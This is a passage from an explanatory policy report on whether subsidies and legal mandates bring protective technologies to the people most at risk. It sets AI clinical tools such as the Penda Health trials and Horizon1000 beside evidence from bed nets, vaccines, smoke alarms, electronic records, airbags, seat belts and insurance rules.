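| 2% (about Penda's level) | 20 | 15.5 | 4.5 | 9 prevented to 2 extra |
| 10% (invented) | 100 | 79 | 21 | 42 prevented to 7 extra |

The first row is close to the trial's own estimate of five fewer failures per 1,000 patients (range: 13 fewer to one extra), which Agweyu and colleagues calculated with a different method. Running the language model cost about 4 cents per patient, so preventing each failure would cost about $9 at Penda and about $2 at the imaginary clinic, not counting computers, staff and training.

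The calculation assumes that AI lowers the odds of failure by the same proportion in both places. It might not, because a clinic with a 10% failure rate may be short of drugs, laboratory tests or staff, and good advice is less useful to an officer who can't act on it. But even if AI lowered the odds by only 5% at the imaginary clinic, it would prevent about as many failures per 1,000 patients as at Penda. The uncertainty also grows with the risk, because the trial can't rule out that the tool is slightly harmful, and a harmful tool would do more damage where more patients are at risk.

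Agweyu and colleagues suggest that clinics with fewer resources than Penda's might benefit more, partly because Penda already audits its clinical officers and gives them feedback. That is plausible, but no one has yet run a trial like Penda's in the clinics with the worst care.

### Who runs the trials, and for how long

A clinic has to be fairly well organised to host a trial. Penda had used electronic records since 2017, and an earlier automatic reminder system that didn't use AI had raised its compliance with national guidelines from 40% to over 90%. A public clinic that keeps paper records couldn't run AI Consult. Even in the United States, *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States* (Brown and Davis, 2025) found only 26 studies of AI or the data systems behind it in rural healthcare between 2010 and April 2025. Few looked at what happened when a rural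 clinic used a tool, and none involved generative AI.

The trials also followed patients only briefly, for 14 days at Penda, eight weeks in Tanzania and six months in ACCESS, whereas diabetes can take years to damage someone's sight. Short trials may miss later benefits, as well as a drop in use once the novelty wears off or a loss of skill among staff who come to rely on the software.

Developers paid for or helped to run some of the research. OpenAI funded the first Penda study, took part in the analysis and chose the doctors who rated the notes. The ACCESS researchers' listed affiliations include Digital Diagnostics, which makes the software. Orbis studied its own tool in Rwanda. These ties don't make the results wrong, and the raters at Penda didn't know which visits had involved AI. The second Penda trial, which the Gates Foundation funded, found no clear benefit to patients, but it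 also measured a harder outcome, so the change of funder may have nothing to do with the result.

Research staff and managers also give a tool more attention during a study than it would get in ordinary use. At Penda, engineers rewrote the software when it ran slowly, and managers tracked each officer's unresolved warnings. In San Diego, the head of the sepsis programme sometimes phoned doctors. A clinic that installs the same software without that support may get results closer to those of Penda's first month, when officers left most of the serious warnings unresolved and treatment errors hardly fell.

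## Subsidies: price experiments and programme evaluations

When people at high risk can't pay for protection, a government or charity can pay instead. The money can go to those people, to the hospitals and clinics that look after them, or to the companies that develop the product. Subsidies for AI are mostly too new for anyone to know how much harm they prevent, but researchers have closely studied older subsidies for bed nets, vaccines, smoke alarms and medical records.

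### Charging for bed nets in Kenya

Bed nets treated with insecticide cut child deaths by at least 20% in parts of Africa where malaria is the leading killer of young children. In the 2000s, aid organisations disagreed about whether to give the nets away or sell them cheaply. Supporters of a small charge thought it would reduce waste because only people who wanted a net would buy one, buyers would feel they ought to use what they had paid for, and the price would keep people from assuming the nets were poor quality.

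Cohen and Dupas (2010), in *Free Distribution or Cost-Sharing?*, tested this at prenatal clinics in western Kenya, where malaria spreads all year. They randomly assigned 16 clinics to give pregnant women free nets or sell them nets at one of three prices, and used four more clinics for comparison. Even the highest price, 40 shillings, was a tenth of a net's cost and less than the 50 shillings pregnant women in the area normally paid.

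| Price of a net | Clinics | Women who took a net | Women using a net (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 5 | 99% | 61% |
| 10 shillings ($0.15) | 5 | 92% | 57% |
| 20 shillings ($0.30) | 3 | 82% | 51% |
| 40 shillings ($0.60) | 3 | 41% | 25% |

The last column multiplies uptake by 62%, the share of net owners who told researchers on an unannounced home visit that they were using their net. Use varied somewhat between the price groups without a pattern, and chance could explain the differences. Cohen and Dupas themselves estimate 65% for free nets and 15% for nets at 40 shillings. The 15% is probably too low, because their sample included every woman who hadn't bought a net but only the buyers they later visited.

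Charging 40 shillings for a net recovers 10% of its cost, so the same budget could pay for about 11% more nets. But nearly 60% of the women who would have taken a free net don't take one at that price.

After putting down their money for a bed net, some women unexpectedly got to draw an envelope that could lower the price, sometimes to nothing. Women who paid less were about as likely to use their nets as women who paid the full price, so there was no sign that paying made people value the net more. Charging also didn't direct nets to the women who most needed them, since buyers were no more likely than other women at prenatal clinics to have anaemia, a common result of repeated malaria.

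The nets also protect neighbours by killing mosquitoes that would otherwise bite them. Cohen and Dupas cite a Kenyan trial in which people living within 300 metres of villages with nets benefited as much as the villagers. Researchers estimate that at least half the population needs nets for this effect to be strong, and no programme that charged for nets had reached that level.

Researchers visited only 226 women at home, few of whom had paid the top price, so the study's findings on use are less certain than those on demand. The women also knew about bed nets from years of advertising. Cohen and Dupas warn that their results don't settle how to price a product people have never heard of, which describes many AI tools. Still, J-PAL, a research network that promotes such experiments, says in its summary *Free Distribution or Cost Sharing?* that the study and others like it helped persuade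 policymakers to reduce charges for basic preventive products.

### Free vaccines for American children

Between 1989 and 1991, measles infected tens of thousands of Americans. Many of the unvaccinated children who caught it had seen a doctor, but doctors often sent families who couldn't afford a vaccine to a public clinic, and some never went.

Congress responded with the Vaccines for Children programme, which began in 1994. The federal government buys vaccines and sends them free to ordinary doctors. The doctors give them to children who are uninsured, on Medicaid or Native American, and to some whose insurance doesn't cover vaccines. About half of American children qualify. Doctors can charge a small fee for the injection but can't turn away a child whose family can't pay it.

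Allison Walker and colleagues at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) studied national survey data from 1995 to 2011 and concluded that the programme had helped reduce racial gaps in vaccination. *Since The Start Of The Vaccines For Children Program, Uptake Has Increased*, which used the same survey up to 2013, also found that racial gaps had narrowed considerably. Vaccination rates rose in every income group, but some gaps between richer and poorer children of the same race grew.

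The programme started everywhere at once, so these studies have no comparison group of similar children without it. Other things changed too, including public health insurance for children and the enforcement of school vaccination rules. An article in Contemporary Pediatrics (2024) credits the programme with preventing about 508 million illnesses and 1.1 million deaths among children born between 1994 and 2023. However, the CDC calculation behind these figures compares routine vaccination with no vaccination at all, and many parents would have vaccinated their children without a subsidy.

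Valier, Yankey and colleagues (2024), in *Vital Signs*, compared children who qualified for free vaccines with those who didn't. Among children born in 2020, those who qualified were 3.8 percentage points less likely to have had a measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and 11.5 points less likely to have completed rotavirus vaccination, according to Medical Xpress (2024). They were 13.8 points less likely to have had a full set of seven vaccines.

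Free vaccines hadn't closed the gap, but it might have been much wider without them. Rotavirus vaccination probably lags further because babies must start it by about 15 weeks of age, whereas a child who misses a measles vaccine can have it later. This suggests the remaining obstacle is getting to the doctor on time, which requires parents to travel and take time off work even when the vaccine is free.

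A subsidy also can't do much when parents don't want a vaccine. KFF's *Recent Changes in Children’s Vaccination Rates by Race and Ethnicity* describes falling vaccination rates and continuing racial gaps. By November 2025, the United States had recorded 44 measles outbreaks that year and its highest number of cases in decades.

### Smoke alarms in two cities

People in homes without smoke alarms are more likely to die in a fire, and poorer households are less likely to have alarms. Mallonee, Istre and colleagues (1996), in *Surveillance and Prevention of Residential-Fire Injuries*, mapped serious fire injuries in Oklahoma City and found an area where the rate was 4.2 times that of the rest of the city. In 1990, volunteers went door to door there and gave 10,100 alarms to 9,291 homes.

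Over the next four years, the rate of serious injuries and deaths in the area fell by 80%, from 15.3 to 3.1 per 100,000 people a year. In the rest of the city, it rose slightly, from 3.6 to 3.9. The subsidy appears to have worked very well, since it went to the people at highest risk and brought their rate close to that of the rest of the city.

The alarms can't explain the whole fall, as Mallonee and colleagues acknowledge. Before the giveaway, 87% of the area's injuries happened in homes without a working alarm. Volunteers reached about 78% of the homes that had no alarm, and 51% of the new alarms were working properly a year later. Even if every working alarm had prevented all injuries in its home, and injuries were spread evenly across the homes without protection, injuries would have fallen by only about 35% (0.87 × 0.78 × 0.51).

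Leaflets and publicity may explain some of the rest. Children playing with fire had caused nearly half of the area's injuries before the giveaway, and caused none afterwards. The area also had few injuries to compare, with 30 in the 32 months before and nine in the four years after. Because the researchers had picked the area for its high rate, the rate would probably have fallen somewhat anyway.

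In the late 1990s, a team in London tested a similar programme in a randomised trial, dividing 40 deprived wards (small electoral districts) into two groups and giving away 20,050 smoke alarms in one of them. *Incidence of fires and related injuries after giving out free smoke alarms* (DiGuiseppi, Roberts and colleagues, 2002) reports that over two years, the injury rate was 1.3 times as high in the wards that received alarms as in the others, with a plausible range from 0.9 to 1.9. The trial found no benefit, though it can't rule out a small one.

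The alarms could hardly have prevented injuries, because few were on the ceiling. When researchers inspected a sample of public housing a year or more later, 16% of homes in the wards given free alarms had a working one, compared with 17% in the other wards.

Deaths and hospital admissions from fires fell by 13% in the London wards that received alarms, but by 50% in the wards that didn't. Without a comparison group, researchers might have credited the alarms with the 13% fall.

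The two programmes were alike in most other ways. Both gave alarms to about 27% of the households in the area and installed fewer than one in ten of the alarms. DiGuiseppi and colleagues suggest that some Londoners couldn't read the instructions, had no tools or worried about what their landlord would say. In small flats, cooking smoke can also set off an alarm so often that people take out the battery. In her review of the trial, *Providing free smoke alarms did not reduce fire related injuries*, nursing researcher Anne Ehrlich adds that tenants may have distrusted people in authority. She argues for protection that residents don't have to maintain, such as sprinklers.

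Even in Oklahoma City, only 45% of the alarms still worked after four years, mostly because people had removed the batteries or moved house. The American Red Cross now sends volunteers to fit free alarms in high-risk neighbourhoods. *Burn Prevention in the Home* (Lord, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the campaign has installed over 3.1 million alarms since 2014 and credits it with saving 2,479 lives, though that figure doesn't come from a trial.

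### Paying hospitals to keep electronic records

In 2009, the US Congress passed the HITECH Act, which paid hospitals and doctors to replace paper records with electronic ones. To qualify, a hospital had to have a system that met federal standards and use it for certain tasks, such as prescribing. From 2015, Medicare cut its payments to hospitals that didn't comply. Acute care hospitals received $21 billion, according to Health Data Management's *HITECH proves pivotal to hospital EHR adoption*.

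Some hospitals, including psychiatric and rehabilitation hospitals, couldn't claim the subsidy. The health policy researchers Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha compared 851 of these hospitals with 4,268 eligible ones from 2008 to 2015 to estimate what would have happened without it.

| Average yearly rise in the share of hospitals with electronic records | Before the payments | After | Change |
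|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible hospitals | 3.2 points | 14.2 points | +11.0 |
| Ineligible hospitals | 0.1 points | 3.3 points | +3.2 |

The difference between the two changes, 7.8 points a year, is the estimated effect of the payments. AJMC, a managed care journal, quotes the researchers' own figure of 8 points. Over five years, that would add up to about 40% of hospitals. The method assumes that both groups would otherwise have sped up equally. That is doubtful, because eligible hospitals were already adopting records faster and software companies had more reason to design for them. But such a large difference is hard to explain without the payments.

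By this measure, HITECH also helped the hospitals that had been slowest to adopt electronic records. *The digital divide in adoption and advanced use of electronic health records* (Anzalone, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that 99% of rural hospitals and nearly all urban ones had certified systems by 2023, so the rural gap in adoption had disappeared.

The gap in what hospitals could do with their records lasted much longer. In 2008, only 2% of hospitals had a comprehensive system, with features such as drug warnings for doctors. In 2020, 75% did, but urban hospitals adopted these systems first, and the gap between urban and rural hospitals grew to 25 percentage points in 2016. The American Hospital Association (2017) reported that in 2015, critical access hospitals were less likely than others to use their records for a wide range of tasks, such as measuring their own performance.

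In 2021–2023, rural hospitals were still 4 to 15 percentage points behind in most advanced uses, including exchanging data with other hospitals. The gap was wider for some uses. In 2023, for example, 71% of urban hospitals and 46% of rural ones reported infectious diseases to health authorities directly from their records. The gap narrowed for eight of the 16 advanced uses that Anzalone and colleagues tracked and widened for the other eight.

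The figures come from the same American Hospital Association survey as those on predictive AI, and they measure what a hospital's system can do, not whether it helps patients. Anzalone and colleagues conclude that payments for adoption alone are unlikely to close the remaining gap. Small hospitals have few technical staff, and they often have to pay fees to connect to other organisations, which continue after a grant ends.

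HITECH helped put the record systems that now supply most predictive AI into almost every hospital. But the gaps it left in data exchange may be slowing the spread of AI to rural hospitals.

### Paying companies to make a vaccine

In 2007, five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to an advance market commitment for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries.

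*Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) describes a $1.5 billion fund for companies that signed ten-year contracts to supply Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries, at no more than $3.50 a dose. Each company's share of the fund depended on how many doses it promised to make. Planners expected to need 200 million doses a year, so a company that promised 30 million (15%) was entitled to $225 million.

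The company received that money as an extra $3.50 a dose, enough for about 64 million doses, or 21% of the 300 million promised over ten years. After that, it would get only the capped price. Linking the money to promised supply mattered because, with a simple bonus on every dose, a company could have built a small factory and collected the whole fund slowly.

Two companies, GSK and Pfizer, signed up in 2010. By 2016, 60 of the 73 eligible countries were using the vaccine, and companies were supplying enough for more than 50 million children a year. By 2018, nearly half the children in the eligible countries had received all three doses, a higher share than in the rest of the world. Kremer and colleagues estimate that the vaccine had saved 700,000 lives.

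The vaccine saves lives, but it isn't clear how much the commitment contributed. It couldn't have prompted much of the original research, since one pneumococcal vaccine was already on sale in rich countries and versions covering the strains common in poorer countries were in late trials. Its main effect would have been to get doses made and delivered sooner.

Kremer and colleagues estimated this by comparing the pneumococcal vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought at around the same time without such a commitment. In Gavi's countries, pneumococcal vaccine coverage caught up with the world average almost five years sooner than rotavirus vaccine coverage did. They calculate that 67 million fewer babies would have received the pneumococcal vaccine if it had spread as slowly as the rotavirus vaccine.

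The comparison is with a single vaccine, and the rotavirus vaccine had a slower start for other reasons. It went on sale in 2006, but the World Health Organization didn't recommend it for children everywhere until 2009, after trials in Africa and Asia. That delay could explain some of the five years.

Gavi's second evaluation concluded that the commitment had sped up vaccination, but that demand might have been high even without it. Kremer and colleagues, who helped design the commitment, accept that nobody knows what would have happened without it. They argue that the vaccine is such good value that even a small chance of faster delivery justified the cost.

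The MSF Access Campaign (2020), run by the charity Médecins Sans Frontières, argues that the designers knew too little about production costs and paid too much for the vaccine. Its price had fallen by only about 15% in a decade, and some countries may be unable to afford it once Gavi stops helping them. Kremer and colleagues agree that at least one company would probably have accepted less.

But they think overpaying was the safer mistake. By their estimate, a price of $3.50 was better than $2 if the lower price carried even a 4% risk that companies would refuse to take part, because a refusal would leave children without the vaccine. The 4% depends on what else donors would do with the savings. Gavi reports that the price has since fallen further, reaching $2 in 2020, after the Serum Institute of India began to compete.

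The commitment also missed some of the children at highest risk. A country could get the vaccine only if at least 70% of its children were already vaccinated against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. The rule kept vaccines from going to places that couldn't deliver them, but it excluded the countries with the weakest health services. India, which has more children than any other eligible country, didn't start using the vaccine until 2017.

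Stop Pneumonia's *Pneumococcal Vaccine Scorecard* (2025) estimates that 20 countries account for 80% of the lives that could still be saved by 2030 if 90% of children everywhere received the vaccine. Eleven of the 20 are fragile or in conflict, and 13 already qualify for Gavi funding. For children in those 13 countries, the price of a dose is probably no longer the main obstacle.

### Vouchers for neglected diseases

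The United States has another way to reward developers, and it costs taxpayers very little. Since 2007, a company that wins approval for a drug or vaccine for a neglected disease, such as river blindness, has received a *priority review voucher*. The voucher entitles its holder to a faster decision on a different drug, typically in about six months instead of ten. Four extra months of sales are worth a lot for a likely bestseller. Companies can sell their vouchers, and prices have ranged from under $70 million to $350 million.

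The nonprofit Medicines Development for Global Health used the prospect of a voucher to raise money for moxidectin, a river blindness drug that US regulators approved in 2018. This is how the scheme should work, since no ordinary investor would have expected to profit from selling the drug to patients.

But a voucher rewards approval in the United States, where few people have these diseases. In 2014, the Canadian company Knight Therapeutics received one for miltefosine, a treatment for the parasitic disease leishmaniasis. India had approved the drug more than a decade earlier. Knight sold the voucher for $125 million. Critics such as Médecins Sans Frontières objected that the drug wasn't new and that Knight had no duty to make it affordable where patients lived. Nina Jain, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues found in 2017 that the scheme had not clearly increased the number of products for neglected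 diseases entering trials.

The advance market commitment paid only for doses that poor countries ordered, but the voucher pays in full even if no patient ever receives the drug. A prize for winning approval of an AI tool for neglected patients would have the same weakness.

### The new money for AI in rural America

In 2025, Congress created the Rural Health Transformation Program, which gives states $50 billion over five years. The law explicitly allows states to use the money to introduce AI, among other technologies. The closest precedent is HITECH, which also paid for technology in hospitals that couldn't easily afford it.

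States share half of the money equally, and officials divide the other half using a mix of need and policy criteria. In the first year, Texas received about $281 million and Rhode Island over $150 million. That is about $60 per rural resident in Texas and more than $1,000 in Rhode Island, a poor match with need.

Federal officials have high hopes for the AI portion. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told senators that AI nurses could provide "concierge care" to rural patients (Zionts and Tahir, 2026, *Patients Wary of Governments, Companies Pushing AI as a Rural Healthcare Solution*). But Zionts and Tahir also cite several reports that found little evidence that AI improves rural patients' health or access to care. It is unclear how well states will track the results.

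Some residents of Hot Springs, South Dakota, told Zionts and Tahir that they didn't want AI involved in their care. But a technology manager at a rural Nebraska hospital said AI was already saving clinicians time and reducing burnout. If that helps a small hospital keep its staff, patients could benefit even from AI that isn't used directly in their care.

One of the programme's rules may work against its AI plans. States can spend no more than 5% of their yearly award on replacing a record system that already meets federal standards. The cap stops the fund from paying for a second round of HITECH. But nearly every rural hospital has a certified system, and some are too limited to run predictive tools well.

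Critics also point out that the law that created the fund cut Medicaid. KFF estimated that the cuts would reduce federal Medicaid spending in rural areas by $137 billion over ten years, far more than the fund provides. A hospital could therefore gain an AI tool but lose the income that pays the nurse who responds to the tool's alerts.

### Medicare payments for each use

Medicare has mostly paid for AI per use, as with the heart test and the eye exam. It had done the same in the early 2000s, when it began paying extra for computer-aided detection, older software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. By 2008, radiologists were using the software on about three-quarters of screening mammograms for women on Medicare.

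Constance Lehman and colleagues (2015) compared about 500,000 mammograms that US radiologists read with the software and 130,000 they read without it. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. Payment had made the technology common before anyone knew whether it worked, and Medicare later stopped paying for it separately. Modern AI has done better in trials such as Sweden's, so the lesson is more about paying for a technology before knowing whether it works than about the technology itself.

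A payment for each use also favours places with many patients. Suppose a clinic buys an eye camera for $10,000, receives $45 for each exam and pays $25 of it to the software company. It needs 500 exams to recover the cost. A city clinic that does 1,000 exams a year would take six months, while a rural clinic that does 100 would take five years. (All these figures except Medicare's $45 are invented.)

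Medicare's temporary payments for new technology can also fail to reach small hospitals. In 2020, Medicare agreed to pay up to $1,040 per patient for software from Viz.ai that alerts specialists when a scan shows a blocked artery in the brain. The software may help most at a small hospital with no stroke specialist. But the payment went to the hospital that admitted the patient, and small hospitals usually transfer such patients. Critical access hospitals couldn't claim it at all, because Medicare pays them under a separate system based on their costs.

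In 2022, Ravi Parikh, a cancer doctor, and Lorens Helmchen, a health economist, warned that paying for AI per use could encourage hospitals to overuse it. They suggested paying for better outcomes, ending payments after a set time, rewarding efforts to reduce bias, and using advance market commitments.

Medicare has begun to move towards paying for outcomes. Its ten-year ACCESS model (unrelated to the eye-screening trial of the same name) is due to start in July 2026. It will pay organisations that use technology to manage long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, but they will receive the full amount only if enough of their patients improve. This should discourage useless tools, but it could also tempt organisations to avoid patients who are unlikely to improve, and those patients may be the ones at greatest risk.

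### AI for a thousand African clinics

In January 2026, the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced Horizon1000, which aims to bring AI to 1,000 primary care clinics and their surrounding communities in African countries by 2028, starting in Rwanda. They committed $50 million in funding, technology and technical support, an average of $50,000 per clinic.

The language model itself should account for little of the subsidy's cost. At the 4 cents per patient that Penda Health paid in Nairobi, a clinic that sees 15,000 patients a year would spend about $600 a year on it. Most of the money can go to computers, internet connections, translation and training, which clinics without electronic records will need before the AI can help them.

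Giveaways of bed nets and smoke alarms are the closest precedents for the programme, because it also gives clinics a free tool whose effect depends on whether people use it. Penda had to coach its staff to act on the tool's warnings, and neither of its trials showed a clear benefit to patients. The programme is therefore expanding access to a promising kind of tool before anyone has shown that it makes patients healthier.

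If the organisers can't equip 1,000 clinics at once, they could answer that question cheaply by choosing at random which ones go first and comparing their patients with those at the clinics still waiting.

Another objection is that OpenAI gains a foothold in countries with little bargaining power. If clinics come to rely on its model, their governments will face the same difficulty as countries that lose Gavi's support, and may have to pay a price they didn't negotiate. A ten-year price cap like the one for the pneumococcal vaccine would reduce that risk, as would software that lets clinics switch to another company's model.

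### What made subsidies reach the people most at risk

The older programmes differed in what they paid for, and these differences go some way towards explaining who benefited.

| Programme | Price to the user | Who delivered or installed it | Upkeep | Who qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free bed nets, Kenya | Nothing | Staff at a prenatal visit | Little needed for 3–5 years | Pregnant women in a malarial area |
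| Vaccines for Children | Nothing, or a small fee | The child's usual doctor | Funded for each new generation | Mostly uninsured or poorer children |
| Smoke alarms, both cities | Nothing | Volunteers at the door, but residents installed most alarms | Left to residents | Homes in high-risk areas |
| HITECH | Set by the hospital's costs | The hospital and its supplier | Mostly left to the hospital | Most hospitals |
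| Pneumococcal vaccine commitment | Low for governments | Existing vaccination services | Price capped for ten years | Poor countries with working vaccination services |

Price cuts matter most when they make the price very low. In Kenya, raising the price of a net from nothing to 10 shillings reduced the number of women who took one by 7%, but raising it from 20 to 40 shillings halved the number. A subsidy that cuts the price of an AI tool from $100 to $50 could therefore do nothing for people who can afford only $5.

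Delivery is harder to judge, since the alarms reached people's doors in both cities, but in London residents had to put them on the ceiling themselves. With AI, the equivalent step could be connecting a tool to a hospital's records, or getting a nurse to respond to its alerts. A programme that pays for software but not for this work relies on people who may already have too much to do.

Money for upkeep is easy to leave out of a subsidy because upkeep has no launch date. *Revisiting the rural and urban divide in hospital health information technology adoption* notes that insurers often pay less for video appointments than for visits in person, and that this has left rural areas short of providers willing to offer them. An AI tool bought with a five-year grant could similarly go unused once the grant ends, particularly since AI needs regular checks as patients and software change.

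Paying providers more only when the people most at risk use a service can be much cheaper than paying more for everyone. Suppose an eye screening costs a provider $6 in a town and $14 in a remote village, in an area with 900 town patients and 100 village patients. At $10 per screening, the provider would lose $4 on each villager, so only the town patients would be screened. Paying $15 for everyone would reach all 1,000 patients for $15,000. Paying $8 in towns and $16 in villages would also reach everyone, for $8,800.

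Such a scheme needs someone to check where the screenings happen. In Cohen and Dupas's study, clinics could earn a monthly bonus worth about $75 if inspectors found no mismanagement. Even so, four of the 11 clinics that charged for nets sold some to people who weren't prenatal patients. The researchers found no mismanagement at the five clinics that gave nets away.

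## Mandates: natural experiments with legal requirements

A subsidy makes protection cheaper but leaves it optional, while a mandate removes the choice for those the law binds, who may be manufacturers, users, insurers or hospitals. Laws take effect on a particular day, often in some states and not others, so researchers can compare people affected by a law with people who are not. Such natural experiments are usually weaker evidence than randomised trials, because states that pass a law early may already have been improving. But they cover whole populations, so they can measure deaths, which most trials of AI are too small to do.

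### Carmakers: airbags and stability control

A 1991 law required American carmakers to fit airbags for the driver and front passenger in every new car from the 1998 model year. To estimate the effect, NHTSA compared frontal crashes with crashes in which front airbags do little, such as side impacts. If deaths in frontal crashes fall relative to deaths in the others once a model gets airbags, the airbags are probably responsible. NHTSA estimated this way that airbags cut a driver's risk of dying in a frontal crash by 29%, and it credits them with saving about 50,000 lives by 2017.

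Early airbags also killed people. The legal test used an unbelted dummy with the build of an average man, in a car that hit a barrier at up to 30 mph. To catch an unbelted man of that size in time, a bag had to inflate so fast that it could kill a small person sitting close to it. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety counted more than 290 deaths from airbags in low-speed crashes between 1990 and 2008. Most were passengers, and over 90% of those passengers were children or babies.

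Elisa Braver and colleagues found in 1997 that passenger airbags cut deaths among front passengers in frontal crashes by 18% overall but raised the risk for children under 10 by 34%, a harm that the overall figure doesn't show.

Regulators then let carmakers fit weaker airbags, and later required tests with dummies the size of small women and children. Nearly 90% of the deaths happened in vehicles built before 1998. Those vehicles stayed on the road for years after these changes, increasingly as cheap used cars.

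Electronic stability control had a smoother history. NHTSA compared the same models before and after they got it and found 34% fewer single-vehicle crashes among cars and 59% fewer among sport utility vehicles. In 2007 the agency predicted that stability control would save 5,300 to 9,600 lives a year once every vehicle had it. But it attributed only 1,547 to 2,534 of these to the rule requiring stability control, because carmakers already planned to fit it to 71% of new vehicles.

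The rule therefore extended stability control to the last 29% of new vehicles. The technology had started on expensive models, so buyers of cheaper new cars probably gained most. NHTSA estimated the cost at about $111 per vehicle.

People who buy used cars had to wait longer for required safety features. Among drivers in New Jersey crashes, Kristina Metzger and colleagues found that those from poorer neighbourhoods were less likely to have stability control or side airbags, because their vehicles were older. A rule for new cars can give cheap models the same safety features as expensive ones, but it doesn't add them to older cars.

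### Drivers and passengers: seat-belt laws

A seat-belt law applies to the cars people already own, so it can protect the driver of a 15-year-old car from the day it takes effect. New York's law, the first in the United States, took effect in December 1984. Nationally, belt use rose from about 14% in 1983 to 49% in 1990.

States passed seat belt laws at different times, which let researchers separate the laws' effect from the national trend. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) found that the laws raised belt use and that higher use reduced deaths, though by less than NHTSA had assumed. They found no good evidence for the popular objection that belted drivers feel safer and drive more carelessly.

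The effect of a seat belt law depends heavily on how it is enforced. Under *secondary* enforcement, police can fine an unbelted driver only after stopping the car for another reason, while *primary* enforcement lets them stop it for the belt alone. Cohen and Einav estimated that primary laws raised belt use by about 22 percentage points and secondary laws by about 11. Charles Farmer and Allan Williams (2005) found that driver death rates fell by about 7% in states that moved from secondary to primary enforcement.

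Sam Harper, Erin Strumpf and colleagues (2014) used the same differences in timing to see who responded. Belt use rose in every education group, but it rose most among people with the least schooling, and this difference was larger under primary enforcement. Christopher Carpenter and Mark Stehr (2008) found that, among high-school students, primary laws had larger effects on those who drank, who are more likely to crash. Seat belt laws reduced traffic deaths in that age group by about 8%.

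Seat belt laws are the clearest case in the record of a protection that did most for the people most exposed. One likely reason is that better-educated and more careful people were already wearing belts, so the law changed little for them. Cars also already had belts, so people only had to wear them.

Primary seat-belt laws give police another reason to stop people, and police don't stop everyone equally. The American Civil Liberties Union reported that in 2014 Florida police gave seat-belt tickets to Black drivers at nearly twice the rate of white drivers. State observers had found about 14% of Black and 8.5% of white people unbelted, a ratio of 1.7, so different habits could explain much of the statewide gap, but they can't easily explain the gap in counties where the ticketing ratio was as high as four.

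A traffic stop can also harm a driver much more than the fine does. A primary law is effective because an officer can stop a driver for breaking that law alone, but those stops expose some of the people it protects to a different harm, which road deaths don't measure.

### Children: vaccines as a condition of school entry

Every US state requires certain vaccines for school, with exemptions. Texarkana, which straddles the border between Texas and Arkansas, provided an early test of such a requirement. In 1970 Arkansas required measles vaccination for school and Texas did not. In the outbreak that began that year, 606 of the 633 cases were on the Texas side, according to Philip Landrigan's study.

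The law alone doesn't explain the difference, because the Arkansas side had also run mass vaccination campaigns. But the pattern was similar elsewhere. In the early 1970s, measles rates were 40% to 50% lower in states with school vaccination laws than in states without them.

School vaccination rules have also narrowed racial gaps. When Illinois began to require hepatitis B vaccination for older children, Julie Morita and colleagues followed pupils in Chicago's public schools and found that Black and Hispanic pupils closed much of their gap with white pupils around the grade where the rule applied. Nearly all children go to school, so the rule reaches families who seldom see a doctor. Since 1994, the Vaccines for Children programme has also meant that few parents have to pay for the required vaccines.

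The people who avoid a mandate may be quite different from those who miss out on a subsidy. Parents who claim exemptions for personal beliefs have tended to live in whiter, better-off areas. California abolished these exemptions from 2016, and the share of kindergarten children with all their required vaccines rose from 92.8% to 95.6% in a year. Medical exemptions also rose, though by much less, so some parents evidently switched to those.

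### Insurers: preventive care without charge

Since 2010, the Affordable Care Act has required most private insurers to cover, without charge, preventive services that an expert panel, the US Preventive Services Task Force, grades A or B. The rule covers roughly 150 million people. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld it but confirmed that the health secretary can remove the panel's members and review its recommendations.

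Hope Norris, Mark Fendrick and colleagues (2022) reviewed 35 studies of what happens when insurers stop charging for preventive care. Use mostly went up, though not for every service, and the gains tended to be larger among people with less money.

The panel gave HIV prevention pills an A grade in 2019, and most plans had to cover them free by 2021. Lorraine Dean and colleagues (2024) estimated from pharmacy records that raising the patient's price from nothing to $10 would about double the share of new prescriptions that people never collect. People who didn't collect their prescriptions were two to three times as likely to get an HIV diagnosis within a year, although they may have differed in other ways from those who did.

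The mandate's effect on uptake is harder to isolate. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimates that, among people who could benefit, the share with a prescription rose from 3% in 2015 to 25% in 2020 and 36% in 2022. That is 4.4 percentage points a year before the mandate took effect and 5.5 afterwards. Cheap generic versions arrived at almost the same time, so the mandate may account for little or none of this small acceleration.

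Legal requirements on insurers also do not help the people without insurance, about 27 million in 2024. In 2023, about 18% of Hispanic, 10% of Black and 6.5% of white Americans under 65 were uninsured. Ten states have not expanded Medicaid to cover more low-income adults, and seven of them are in the South, where about half of new HIV diagnoses occur.

Such a rule can therefore help everyone with insurance and still widen the gap between groups. Suppose it doubles use of a service from 20% to 40% among insured people, while use among the uninsured stays at 5%. In a group where 94% have insurance, use rises from 19.1% to 37.9%. In a group where 82% do, it rises from 17.3% to 33.7%. The difference between them grows from 1.8 points to 4.2. (The usage figures are invented.)

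This rule would apply to a protective AI service only if the panel gave it an A or B. Until then, insurers can charge for it or refuse to cover it.

### Hospitals: desegregation as the price of Medicare

In the early 1960s many Southern hospitals kept Black patients in separate wards or turned them away. Title VI of the 1964 Civil Rights Act banned racial discrimination by anyone who receives federal money, but at first this gave hospitals little reason to change. That changed when Medicare began paying hospitals in July 1966, because a hospital that stayed segregated could not get the money. Federal inspectors visited hospitals across the South, and most of the hospitals had officially desegregated within months.

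This mandate was tied to a subsidy. A hospital could legally refuse, but it would lose payment for most of its elderly patients while competitors got paid.

The best-known study of Medicare's desegregation requirement is about infants, although Medicare mainly insures people over 65. Douglas Almond, Kenneth Chay and Michael Greenstone (2006) found that deaths of Black infants in the rural South fell sharply after 1965. Much of the fall was in deaths from diarrhoea and pneumonia after the first month of life, which hospital care can often prevent. In Mississippi, they used the dates on which hospitals qualified for Medicare to compare counties that desegregated earlier and later. They concluded that desegregation enabled 5,000 to 7,000 more Black infants to survive between 1965 and 1975.

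Other anti-poverty programmes that began in the same decade could also explain the gains. Medicaid is unlikely to account for the early gains in Mississippi, since the state didn't start it until 1970.

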